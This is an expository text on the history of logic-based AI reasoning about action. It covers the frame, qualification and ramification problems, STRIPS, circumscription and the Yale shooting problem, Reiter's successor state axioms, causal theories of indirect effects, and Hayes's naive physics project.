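Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program that needed no frame axioms. They worked at SRI on Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. Their colleague Cordell Green had already used the situation calculus and a theorem prover to plan for the robot. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that Green's work showed them how hard it was to specify what an action does not affect. They wanted a planner that worked, so they used an ordinary procedure instead of logic to calculate an action's effects.

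In STRIPS, a state of the world is a list of sentences, and each action has three parts. The preconditions must be true before the robot can act. The delete list contains the sentences the action makes false, and the add list contains those it makes true. When the robot paints block A blue, the program deletes "A is red" and adds "A is blue". The sentence "A is on the table" remains in the list because nothing has removed it, so the program doesn't need to prove that the block didn't move. The world of 20 actions and 100 fluents takes 20 action descriptions instead of 4,000 frame axioms.

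The convention that an action affects only what its delete and add lists mention became known as the STRIPS assumption. STRIPS also assumed that only one action could occur at a time, that every action was effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changed except through the robot's planned actions. If a person walked into the room and took block A, the program's list of facts would still contain "A is on the table".

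Facts that the program had worked out from other facts also caused trouble. It might conclude from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other. If one box then moved, the conclusion could remain in the list, so Fikes and Nilsson had to record which basic facts each conclusion depended on. In their retrospective they call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". Vladimir Lifschitz gave a precise account in 1987, with a proof that the method is sound, and *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* is a version of that proof written for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Soundness here means that the list stays true if the descriptions of the actions are correct, so a delete list with a missing entry still leads to false sentences.

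### Minimising what is abnormal

STRIPS assumed persistence without stating it in logic. McCarthy wanted to state it as a default, so that a fact carries over from one situation to the next unless there is a reason for it to change. Frame axioms are too rigid for this because many have exceptions. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of someone who wakes up and eats breakfast. An axiom that people who are awake are still awake after eating breakfast would be rather arbitrary and occasionally false.

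McCarthy's proposal replaces all the frame axioms with a single axiom about what is normal:

If fact f is true in situation s, then f is still true in result(a, s), the situation after action a, unless f is *abnormal* with respect to a in s.

The builders then declare the abnormal cases. They might state that a block's old colour is abnormal with respect to painting it a new colour. The axiom still doesn't imply that the painted block is on the table, because nobody has stated that its location is not abnormal. A further step, called circumscription, adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it to be.

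In logic, a *model* of the axioms is a complete account of what is true in each situation that makes every axiom true. A model is *minimal* if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Circumscription considers only the minimal models, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all of them. In the model where painting the block moves it to the shelf, the block's location is abnormal with respect to painting. Another model has the same abnormalities except for that one, so the first model is not minimal. In the minimal models, the block is still on the table.

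### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and Drew McDermott, who were at Yale (this is not the McDermott who built XCON), tested the method on a short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. The axioms are:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
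4. Facts that are not abnormal with respect to an action are still true after it.

The axioms include no effects of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded when someone fires it, and the person should die. But Hanks and McDermott found two minimal models.

| | The gun stays loaded | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
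| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only abnormality | Being alive, with respect to shooting in S2 | Being loaded, with respect to waiting in S1 |

The right-hand column satisfies all the axioms, even though it looks absurd. We can construct it by working backward from the end of the story, starting with the assumption that being alive is normal with respect to the shot. The person therefore survives, so the gun can't have been loaded in S2, by axiom 3. It was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which makes being loaded abnormal with respect to waiting, by axiom 4. Everything else can be normal.

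Circumscription can't rule this model out, because the other model's abnormalities would have to be a proper subset of this one's. Each model has exactly one abnormality, and the two are different, so neither set contains the other. Choosing the model with fewer abnormalities doesn't help either, because they have the same number. Only what is true in both minimal models follows from the axioms, so the program can prove that the person is alive after the wait, but not whether the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

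The logic also allows two outcomes in other cases, sometimes rightly. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, it doesn't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, and that seems correct. In the shooting story, however, everyone agrees on the outcome. People work forward through the story and accept a change only when something causes it, while circumscription takes no account of causes or the order of events. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other logics for default reasoning, so the fault wasn't limited to McCarthy's version.

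This failure came from the way the logic defined what it means for a fact to persist by default. The axioms were few and true, and the story stayed within their scope. The failure was fairly safe, because a program that follows the logic correctly will report that it can't determine whether the person is alive. But Hanks and McDermott observed that people who built practical programs had been using default rules informally, hoping that logicians would eventually justify them. The story showed that such a justification might not exist.

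Researchers quickly proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, since the gun's unloading would come before the person's death. Lifschitz extended circumscription to express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late changes was now the real theory, and that the logic was only a complicated way of writing it down. The preference also gives odd answers when people reason backwards. Suppose someone loads the gun, waits through Monday and Tuesday, and then finds it empty. Preferring the latest possible change implies that the gun was still loaded on Monday night, although nothing in the story makes one day more likely than the other.

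Progress was slow for some years. Erik Sandewall collected about a dozen test stories, including variants of the Yale shooting problem, and concluded in 1991 that most popular approaches failed on them.

### One axiom per fluent

Another approach is to state which actions could have caused a given change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits it to Andrew Haas, who proposed it in 1987, and gives the example of a robot holding an object. If the robot is no longer holding the object, then it put it down. If the robot did something else, it must still be holding the object. This single sentence about change replaces a separate frame axiom for each action other than putting something down.

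Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, turned this into a systematic method. Brachman and Levesque explain the derivation step by step, and it works as follows for the fluent "the gun is loaded", if the possible actions are loading, unloading, waiting and shooting:

1. Collect the effects. Loading makes the fluent true. Unloading makes it false, and so does shooting, if the gun holds one bullet.
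2. Assume that this list is complete. Then if the gun was not loaded and now is, the action was loading. If it was loaded and now is not, the action was unloading or shooting.
3. Turn these statements around. If the gun was loaded and the action was neither unloading nor shooting, it is still loaded. If it was not loaded and the action was not loading, it is still not loaded. These are frame axioms, and nobody had to think of them separately.
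4. Combine everything into one sentence:

loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load, or [loaded(s) and a ≠ unload and a ≠ shoot]

This is the *successor state axiom* for the fluent. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor shooting. The method also requires that no action make a fluent both true and false, and that different names stand for different actions, since otherwise "wait" could be another name for "unload".

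The shooting story now has only one outcome. The gun is loaded in S1 because the action was loading, and it is still loaded in S2 because waiting is neither unloading nor shooting. By the successor state axiom for being alive, a person is alive after an action if and only if they were alive before it and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun, so the person is dead in S3. A gun that unloads itself contradicts the axiom for "loaded", so the story in the right-hand column is no longer a model. Ordinary deduction is enough, without defaults or minimising. Similarly, a block is on the table after an action if the action put it there, or if it was already there and the action didn't move it elsewhere. Painting doesn't move a block, so A is on the table in S1.

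For 20 actions and 100 fluents, the method needs 100 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 20 axioms for the actions' preconditions. These 120 axioms replace the effect axioms and up to 4,000 frame axioms. The requirement about names adds 190 statements that one action is not another, but a program can generate these from a list of the 20 names. The successor state axioms are also reasonably short, because each one includes only the actions that affect its fluent. If every action changes three fluents, the 100 axioms cover 60 effects in total.

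### The event calculus

In the situation calculus, a program reasons about what would be true if someone performed certain actions in a certain order. Brachman and Levesque note that the basic version has no way to state when an action occurs or how long it takes, or even that it has actually happened. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, uses a timeline instead. The builders list which events start each fluent and which end it, and a simple version needs just one general axiom about persistence:

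A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it.

Suppose someone loads the gun at time 4 and fires it at time 10. The gun is still loaded at time 10 because the loading started the fluent "loaded" and no recorded event ended it. The record doesn't have to include waiting. For the world of 20 actions and 100 fluents, the builders write the general axiom and about 60 statements of which actions start or end which fluents.

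The phrase "no event in between" relies on a default, usually a form of the closed-world assumption, that any event not in the record didn't happen. If someone later adds that the gun was unloaded at time 7, the program withdraws the conclusion that the person died. Successor state axioms reach the same result differently. With these axioms, a situation's name includes the sequence of actions, so a story in which the gun is unloaded concerns a different situation.

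### How far the problem is solved

Brachman and Levesque require a solution to derive all the frame axioms systematically from the effect axioms and to keep the result short. Reiter's method, which uses successor state axioms, meets both requirements. It is fair to say that it solves the frame problem McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, which was how to avoid writing a separate condition for every action and every fluent. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor use the same name for a wider problem, how to find what matters to a decision without checking everything, which successor state axioms don't address.

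Reasoning with successor state axioms is a separate problem from writing them. A program can answer a question by working backwards. To find out whether A is on the table after ten actions, it checks whether the tenth action moved A. If not, it checks whether A was on the table after nine actions, and so on back to S0. This is efficient for a single question about a short plan, but the program repeats the work for every question, and the work grows with the length of the history. Thielscher's fluent calculus addresses this by describing each action by the difference it makes to the whole state, so the rest carries over in one step, much as in STRIPS but within logic.

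The subtitle of Reiter's paper calls the method a simple solution "(sometimes)". In its basic form, the method requires every action to have a definite outcome, so there is no successor state axiom for whether a coin shows heads after a toss unless something in the situation before the toss determines the result. The basic situation calculus also cannot express simultaneous actions, continuous processes or events that nobody has named. Researchers later extended the notation to cover many of these cases.

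Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, worked through Sandewall's stories using statements about what can cause each change, and got the intended conclusions in nearly all of them without any default reasoning. This strongly supports the general approach, but Schubert thought the completeness assumption in step 2, which is behind Reiter's "if and only if", breaks down in realistically complex domains. For example, a robot that goes to a chair ends up next to it, but it would be wrong to conclude that the robot can get there only by going to the chair. It may go to a table and end up next to the chair as well, and whether it does may depend on details of its route that the model leaves out.

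Schubert replaced the single strong statement with two weaker ones. A robot that goes to the chair ends up next to it, and a robot that has ended up next to the chair must have gone to the chair or to something near it. If the robot goes to the far end of the room, the program can infer that it did not end up next to the chair. If the robot goes to the table, the program correctly leaves the question open.

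In the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, an online debate among researchers, one participant complained of the "miserable state of research in nonmonotonic reasoning and action". The complaint was about the whole field and doesn't show any fault in Reiter's derivation. Work on the approach has continued. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* (2023) describes a planner based on the situation calculus and rejects the common belief that such planners can't be efficient.

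### Actions and effects that nobody listed

All these solutions assume that the builders have listed every action that can occur and all its direct effects. STRIPS needs complete add and delete lists, Reiter's method needs a complete list of causes for each fluent, and the event calculus needs complete lists of effects and events. (An action's preconditions and indirect effects raise further problems.) Assuming that these lists are complete is often reasonable within a fixed scope, but outside that scope the assumption changes how a program fails.

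Suppose the builders of the block world add a new action, sanding a block, and forget that sanding removes paint. With separate frame axioms, nothing connects a block's colour before sanding with its colour afterwards, so the program can't prove an answer if somebody asks what colour A is after sanding. The builders will probably notice that something is missing. With a successor state axiom for colour, the program wrongly proves that A is still blue, because the axiom applies to every action and implies that a block keeps its colour unless the action is listed as changing it, and sanding isn't listed.

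Brachman and Levesque say the axioms are short partly because they make statements about all actions. A hundred axioms can replace thousands because each one covers every action the builders did not mention, including those they never considered. Where the original model left a gap, the compact one contains a definite and sometimes false statement. In McCarthy's terms, the solutions make a model much easier to extend, but they also remove the warning that a gap would have given.

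A similar error occurs when an event is missing from the program's record. If a cleaner puts block A on the shelf overnight, the program's history of actions doesn't include the move, and in the morning the program will prove that A is on the table. Schubert argued that people can reasonably claim to have a full list of what has happened without being omniscient. Someone in the room can usually vouch for the last few minutes. A storyteller can vouch for the story, because readers expect to be told about anything relevant. A planner can arrange for nobody to interfere. Schubert admitted that a prankster might still come out of the closet and repaint the wall, but thought it sensible to reason with practical certainty and revise afterwards.

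This is a good defence of the weak form of the assumption, that hand-built models are dependable for a short time in a small space with someone watching. It doesn't extend to a household robot left alone for a month. The list of objects may also be incomplete. *Planning as Theorem Proving with Heuristics* notes that conventional planners assume the only objects that exist are the ones they have names for. It calls this assumption unrealistic and shows that a planner based on theorem proving can avoid it.

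Shakey's builders couldn't ignore these problems, because the state of the real rooms often differed from what STRIPS had predicted. They added a program that monitored each plan as the robot carried it out. After every step, the program checked whether the goal had already been reached. If not, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still work, and continued from there. If no such point existed, STRIPS made a new plan.

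Such a monitor can make up for a false axiom. Suppose the goal is a smooth blue block, and the plan is to paint block A and then sand it. Afterward, the robot's camera shows bare wood. The monitor returns to the painting step, and the robot repaints the block, which is then both smooth and blue. But the axiom is still false, so the robot will waste paint on the next block as well. The monitor also checks only the facts that the goal and the remaining steps depend on, and it treats the sensor readings as correct. If dust from the sanding settles on block B while its paint is wet, the robot will finish its plan for A without detecting the damage.

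## The qualification and ramification problems

A planner needs to know what each action requires and everything it brings about, but both are hard to list in full. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to succeed. The *ramification problem* is how to derive an action's indirect effects without writing each one down.

### The rowboat

McCarthy illustrates the qualification problem with a rowboat in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. Suppose a program has the rule that anyone who rows a boat across a river ends up on the other bank. The rule is false if the boat has no oars, so the program's builders add a requirement for unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. The rule is still false if the boat leaks. McCarthy observed that adding enough of these conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and that anyone can still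 think of another.

McCarthy also imagined giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who asks why the party doesn't walk to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Told the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it, and nothing in the puzzle rules out either possibility. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that the boat is sound and that there is no other way across, because people solve the puzzle without such assurances.

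Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* identifies three separate difficulties in the qualification problem, using another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe.

- **Writing the conditions down.** The car also needs fuel, a connected battery and intact wiring, and the list has no obvious end.
- **Checking them.** A driver who inspected the wiring and the tailpipe before every trip would hardly go anywhere, and a program that had to prove each condition would have the same trouble.
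- **Expressing them.** If the knowledge base has no term for tailpipes, nobody can even state the condition.

A faster computer would help check the conditions, and more staff could write a longer list of them, but extra conditions are no use until the builders have terms to express them.

### A default for the boat

McCarthy's remedy was the rule that a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. The program's builders list the hindrances they know about, such as a leak or a missing oar, in separate sentences. The program then uses circumscription to assume that no hindrance exists unless its facts imply one. If they imply none, it concludes that the boat is usable, without needing a complete list of hindrances or checking each one listed.

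McCarthy admitted that, taken literally, such a rule conveys no information, since it amounts to the claim that a tool works unless it doesn't. The rule is useful in practice because it prompts the program to make a plan that uses the tool.

One drawback of the default is that the ontology must include "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of thing, which leads to odd questions, such as whether the lack of oars is all that is wrong. McCarthy accepted this because people already talk this way in ordinary language. He challenged anyone who disagreed to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" some other way.

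A more practical problem is that hindrances interact. Ginsberg and Smith describe a robot that pushes blocks around a floor and can't move a block to an occupied place. But if a rod joins blocks A and B, the robot can push A into B's place, because B moves too. The rule about occupied places therefore needs an exception for joined blocks. If block C stands just behind B, B can't move, and the exception needs its own exception. Each rule about hindrances has to account for the indirect effects of the action. Even without rods, each of n blocks has n − 1 places that other blocks occupy, so a program that records every hindrance in advance needs n(n − 1) entries, or 9,900 for 100 blocks.

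Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead, since bridges and sea monsters are unlikely. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think of such possibilities, so they can't yet assign them probabilities.

### A crossing that fails

Suppose a delivery robot keeps a rowboat at a jetty, and its knowledge base contains these sentences:

- The robot and the boat are at the jetty.
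- The boat has two unbroken oars, which fit its rowlocks.
- If a boat leaks or lacks an oar, something prevents its use.
- If nothing prevents the use of a boat, rowing it across takes the robot to the other bank.

A customer on the other bank orders a parcel.

1. The inference engine looks for an action that would get the robot across, and finds rowing.
2. It checks for hindrances. The boat has both oars and nobody has reported a leak, so by default nothing prevents its use.
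3. It concludes that rowing will work. The robot loads the parcel and sets off.
4. After two metres the boat stops. The night before, its owner chained it to a post below the waterline, and the knowledge base has no term for chains.

All four sentences were true, including the last, because the chain did prevent the boat's use. The program also applied its logic correctly. In ordinary deduction, this would guarantee a true conclusion, but circumscription guarantees only that the conclusion is true in the minimal models, where the boat has no hindrances beyond those the facts require. The real situation at the jetty fitted all the facts but included one additional hindrance, so it was not a minimal model.

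McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the facts include everything relevant, which the program has to assume. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, because by convention the setter mentions everything that matters. McCarthy therefore called circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles but a rule of conjecture in life. He suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan. This would help with a leak, since the robot could inspect the bottom of the boat, but not much with the chain, because the program could not represent what it was looking for.

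After the failure, the program can record that something prevented the crossing, but not whether the same thing will affect that boat tomorrow or the boat next to it. A person can then add that a chained boat is unusable, without changing the rule about rowing. The default makes the model easier to extend, which was the first of McCarthy's two conditions for avoiding brittleness. It does not help meet the second, because the robot had no warning before it set off.

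### A suitcase with two latches

Lists of effects are no easier to complete. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) imagines someone flipping a switch to turn off a light. Somebody else then walks into a chair in the dark and knocks it into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Someone building a world model would not list the alarm among the effects of flipping the switch.

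Even short chains can require many descriptions. Thielscher calculates that if a switch belongs to n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb, a full list of the outcomes of flipping it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits.

An alternative is to write down a general law, called a *constraint*, that holds in every situation, and let the program work out the effects. Lin's *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* gives an example from programming. In a large C program, it is hard to say which other pointers are affected when one changes, but the underlying law is simply that pointers to the same location have the same value. Such a law works for every action, including ones that the builders add later.

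A constraint alone is not enough, however, as a suitcase from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, illustrates. It has two latches and a spring, and the lid springs open when both latches are up:

up(latch 1) ∧ up(latch 2) → open

Suppose latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Someone flips latch 1 up. If nothing else changed, both latches would be up on a closed suitcase, which violates the constraint, so at least one other fact must change. There are two ways to satisfy the constraint with a single further change:

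| | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Down | Up | Closed |
| Intended result | Up | Up | Open |
| Unwanted result | Up | Down | Closed |

In the unwanted result, opening latch 1 closes latch 2. A preference for the fewest changes can't exclude it, because both results change one fact besides latch 1. The constraint even seems to support it, since it is logically equivalent to "if latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, then latch 2 is down". Someone inspecting the suitcase can use this rule to infer the position of a hidden latch, but the rule doesn't describe what makes a latch move. Thielscher calls this the difference between evidential and causal information, which a plain constraint doesn't distinguish.

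### Giving the constraint a direction

Lin's solution was to add causation to the logic explicitly. Caused(p, v, s) means that in situation s something causes the fact p to have the truth value v. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

up(latch 1, s) ∧ up(latch 2, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

The program assumes that the only causes are those its rules require, and that a fact stays the same unless something causes it to change. Flipping latch 1 causes it to be up. No rule gives latch 2 a cause to move, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to open. The unwanted result is impossible because it requires latch 2 to move without a cause, and the new rule, unlike the old constraint, can't be reversed to provide one.

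Thielscher's method reaches the same result in steps. The builders write the plain constraint and add a list of which facts can influence which. Here each latch can influence the lid, but the latches can't influence each other and the lid can't influence them. The constraint connects three facts, so there are six ways in which a change in one might force a change in another. The list of influences leaves only two:

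- Latch 1 going up causes the suitcase to open, if latch 2 is up.
- Latch 2 going up causes the suitcase to open, if latch 1 is up.

A program can generate these causal relationships automatically. When someone acts, it first works out the direct effects, then applies the relationships one at a time until the result satisfies every constraint. For the switch in ten circuits, it needs 40 relationships instead of 2,048 descriptions.

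Working in steps also allows for events too brief to appear in the final result. In one of Thielscher's circuits, closing a switch completes a lamp's circuit but also activates a relay that breaks it. A nearby detector stays on once it registers light. Since the lamp may have flashed, the detector could end up on or off, and Thielscher's method gives both answers. A method that minimises change gives only "off", because that result requires fewer changes.

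Causal rules proved practical. Lin built a system that compiles them into successor state axioms and STRIPS-style action descriptions, although it has to write out each rule separately for every named object. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey of planners based on logic programming, includes a modified version of the suitcase example in which causal laws connect the latches to the lock.

In a published debate, Grünwald objected to the idea of causation behind these rules, because it isn't clear what has to happen in the real world for a fact to "be caused" to have a truth value. The suitcase shows why this might matter. If both latches are up, Lin's rule causes the lid to be open, so nobody can just close it. Norman McCain and Hudson Turner accepted this consequence and held that closing the lid requires moving a latch at the same time. But a person can hold the lid shut by hand. *Reasoning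 about Action*, a paper on a different logic for actions, raises the question of how to represent this, since the only direct effect of holding the lid is to keep the world as it is.

### Blocked action or further effect

The two problems conflict because both involve actions that would violate a constraint. One such constraint is that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust. If a driver turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe, the engine may not start, in which case the constraint has blocked the action. Or the engine may start and blow the potato out, in which case the constraint has given the action a further effect. Ginsberg and Smith point out that the constraint is the same in both cases, and that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not stop the space shuttle.

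No single policy for handling violated constraints works in every case. One program might always look for a further effect that would satisfy the constraint. If told to put block A on block B, where block C already sits, it would conclude that C moves off B. Another program might always treat a violation as a sign that the action is impossible. It would conclude that nobody can flip the suitcase's second latch, because the lid is closed.

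Ginsberg and Smith's answer, which they developed in the late 1980s, was that the modeller should name the constraints that can block each action. The program then evaluates an action as follows:

1. It sets aside the blocking constraints and works out the result of the action, removing as few recorded facts as it can.
2. It checks whether this result violates any of the constraints it set aside.
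3. If so, the action is impossible. Otherwise the result stands.

For pushing blocks, the blocking constraint is that two blocks can't be in the same place. When the robot pushes A into B's place, the rod pushes B onward, so no two blocks coincide and the move succeeds. If C is behind B, B and C would end up in the same place, so the move fails. This single constraint replaces all the separate exceptions. Ginsberg and Smith show that checking it takes almost no extra computation when nothing blocks the action.

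Ginsberg and Smith acknowledged that their method had limits. In one example, a room has two air ducts in the floor, with a plant on one of them, and a robot puts a television on the other. Either the room becomes stuffy or the trapped air pushes the plant off. The outcome depends on the plant's weight, which nobody has recorded, so the program draws neither conclusion. The modeller must still list some conditions that don't follow from any constraint, such as a robot's inability to lift a stack of objects. The method can also identify a blocked action without predicting what happens if someone attempts it. Ginsberg and Smith explicitly left aside conditions that the model's vocabulary can't express.

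Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, objected that their approach confuses the state of the world with a description of it. The program removes sentences from a list, so the result can depend on how they are worded. For example, if the list contains the single sentence "the cup is on the table and the lamp is on", the program has to delete the whole sentence when the robot moves the cup, and so loses the information about the lamp. If the list had contained two separate sentences, the program would have kept the one about the lamp. Winslett's alternative avoids this serious fault by comparing possible states of the world instead of lists of sentences. But comparing states doesn't help with the suitcase, where the unwanted state is as close to the original as the intended one.

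*A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) requires every change to have a cause and uses causal laws for both kinds of constraint. Thielscher illustrates this with the constraint that only living turkeys walk. If a hunter shoots a walking turkey, its death causes it to stop walking, which is a further effect. If the hunter tries to lure a dead turkey into walking, the turkey would have to come back to life to satisfy the constraint, but walking doesn't cause life. No acceptable result exists, so the program classifies the action as impossible. The direction of causation settles both cases, so the modeller doesn't have to specify which constraints block actions.

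Thielscher found that a causal law of this kind sometimes isn't specific enough. Suppose a turkey can't be alive while it is on an open trapdoor. Opening the trapdoor under the turkey kills it, but trying to lure the turkey onto a trapdoor that is already open fails, because it is too alert to step there. McCain and Turner's law for this case has two conditions, the turkey's position and the open door, and doesn't specify which came about last. In Thielscher's approach, a particular change triggers each causal relationship, so the program can include one in which opening the door kills the turkey and leave out one in which stepping onto the trapdoor does.

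This gives the right answers, but only because Thielscher had decided how alert the turkey was. If the turkey were careless, the constraint and the actions would not change, but the modeller would have to add an influence. *Modeling Complex Domains of Actions and Change* describes a similar choice about a person riding an animal. When the animal moves, the rider may move with it or stop riding. The modeller gets the preferred outcome by stating it as a direct effect, even though a constraint already implies it as an indirect one.

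Recent work hasn't removed the choice between refusing an action and replacing the fact it conflicts with. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) presents a method for updating a knowledge base after an action, with a proof that it derives indirect effects without anyone listing them and detects contradictions instead of silently repairing them. But when an action would contradict the knowledge base, both options can be consistent with all the constraints, and the paper treats the choice as a matter of policy for the particular field.

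### A strap around the suitcase

Formal methods therefore solved a substantial part of the ramification problem. Once people have written down the constraints and the direction of influence, a program can work out long chains of indirect effects and often detect when an action is impossible. For the qualification problem, defaults removed the need to list and check every condition before acting. In both cases, people still have to supply the premises. Thielscher remarks that one can't expect a program to derive an indirect effect if its knowledge base contains no hint of it.

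Causal rules also have qualifications. Suppose a traveller has put a strap around the suitcase. When someone flips the second latch, Lin's rule implies that the lid is open, but the strap holds it shut. The builders could change the rule so that the lid opens unless something prevents it, as McCarthy did with the boat. The program would then give the right answer if someone had recorded both the strap and the fact that straps hold lids shut. Otherwise, it would still conclude that the lid is open.

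## Writing axioms for everyday objects and substances

Loaded guns and suitcases made convenient tests for theories of action because they involve so few facts. Patrick Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy, thought AI researchers had spent too long on such toy problems. He argued that a model of what people know about the physical world would be orders of magnitude larger and would need different methods. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978, he proposed building one by writing down in logic how things fall, lean, leak, break and fit inside one another. He called this everyday knowledge *naive physics*. The idea is older than AI. The philosophical essay *Naive Physics* describes a 1923 book of the same name in which the psychologists Otto Lipmann and Hellmuth Bogen studied schoolchildren's practical physics.

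### The plan of the manifesto

*The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) lists Hayes's four requirements for the formalisation. It should cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena, describe them in reasonable detail, use one logical framework throughout, and be dense, with many facts for each concept. Density matters because a symbol in a formal theory has only the meaning the axioms give it. If the only axiom about cups is that they hold liquid, "cup" could just as well mean a bucket or a lake bed. An axiom that a cup holds less than a litre excludes both.

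Hayes expected the concepts to fall into clusters, such as support, liquids, or inside and outside, each held together by many axioms. Each member of a committee would formalise one cluster, and they would meet from time to time to fit the results together. Nobody would write a program until the formalisation was largely complete. He thought that the compromises needed to make a program run fast enough would distort the knowledge in it, and that a working program would make its builders too confident that the knowledge was right.

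### Coffee in a jug

Hayes worked out the liquids cluster himself in a companion paper, *Ontology for Liquids*. Liquids are hard to describe in a vocabulary made for blocks. Block A is still block A after a robot paints it, and two blocks are still two blocks when one sits on the other, so a program can give each block a name and keep using it.

Suppose a program calls the coffee in a jug "coffee 1", and someone pours half of it into a cup. The name could now refer to what is in the jug, what is in the cup, or both together. Adding milk turns two named things into one, and spilling the cup turns one thing into dozens of drops, some of which run together again. The program's builders can't name all the parts in advance, because there are endless ways to divide a jug of coffee.

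Hayes used two ways of identifying a liquid. The first is by place, so "the coffee in this cup" means whatever coffee the cup contains, and it shrinks when someone drinks and grows when someone refills it. The second follows a particular piece of liquid wherever it goes. A river identified by place is the same river it was a century ago, even though the pieces of water in it keep changing. People need both ways to reason about pouring, since the coffee in the jug shrinks and the coffee in the cup grows, while the piece of coffee that moves between them stays the same. Hayes still held this view in 2013, when he wrote in a mailing-list post that some such distinction is necessary for liquids that move from one place to another.

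During the pouring there is also a column of coffee between the spout and the cup. It may last five seconds, with different coffee in it at every moment. To describe such things, Hayes introduced *histories*, which are regions of space followed through a stretch of time. The column's history begins when coffee first leaves the spout and ends when the last of it lands. Its upper end touches the history of the jug, and its lower end touches the history of the cup. The drawback, as Davis (2017) notes in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, is that the axioms must also state that every history anyone will need exists.

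With this vocabulary, Hayes could derive that a closed bathtub eventually overflows if water keeps flowing in. Much later, Brodaric, Hahmann and Gruninger (2016) used his work together with a philosophical theory of parts to describe bodies of water, so that organisations could combine their water data.

Even short inferences about liquids take a lot of writing. Davis examines a sentence from a biology textbook about a lake that splits in two when the water level falls, separating two populations of fish. He uses eight premises to derive that fish from the two populations can't meet, and leaves out the underlying axioms of space and motion. One premise is that a fish is always inside a lake, which he calls "something of a cheat", since a fish can leave the water but will soon die. The derivation also covers only the original fish, but the textbook's point depends on their descendants. Davis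 estimates that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

### A nugget of gold

Solid substances cause a related problem, which Copeland found in Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense. Cyc's builders defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold nuggets, rings, teeth and so on. But a gold nugget may contain quartz. If it counts as an instance of gold, it should equally count as an instance of quartz, so the two sets overlap. If every piece of gold contained some quartz and every piece of quartz some gold, the sets would have the same members, and by Cyc's definition gold and quartz would be the same substance.

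Counting only the pure gold inside the nugget does not solve the problem, because the gold may be scattered through the rock in specks or divided into two regions by a thin layer of quartz. Someone still has to decide whether the nugget contains one instance of gold or two, and how many instances there are in a seam of nuggets packed together. Until then, neither "is an instance of gold" nor the set is well defined.

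Copeland also considered treating gold as one scattered object whose parts are all the pieces of gold in the world. Unlike a set, such an object can come into existence, and a person can own it. But "gold is valuable" also implies that a brass buckle would have been valuable had it been gold. No statement about the gold that actually exists implies this, whether the builders treat that gold as a set or as one object.

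A program can avoid some of these questions by weighing instead of counting. Five grams of gold weigh the same however the specks are arranged, so a program that only priced nuggets would never have to determine how many instances it was pricing. Copeland accepted that poor definitions would probably matter little while Cyc was small, but predicted that they would disrupt it as it grew. He gave no example of a wrong answer that Cyc had produced for this reason. His objection does show that Cyc's builders began entering knowledge in bulk before they had finished defining one of their most basic terms.

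### How to crack an egg

Hayes's committee never met. By 1998 Davis could think of no more than a dozen researchers who had done the kind of work Hayes had in mind, even on a broad reading of the manifesto. Some of them were then trying a smaller project, in which several people would independently formalise the same everyday event and apply what they learned to the next one.

Davis had contributed the event to an online collection of challenges. Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page* describes a cook hitting a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, which cracks the shell in half. Holding the egg over the bowl, the cook pulls the halves apart, and the contents fall gently in. At the end, all the contents are in the bowl, the yolk is unbroken, and the cook is holding the two halves of the shell.

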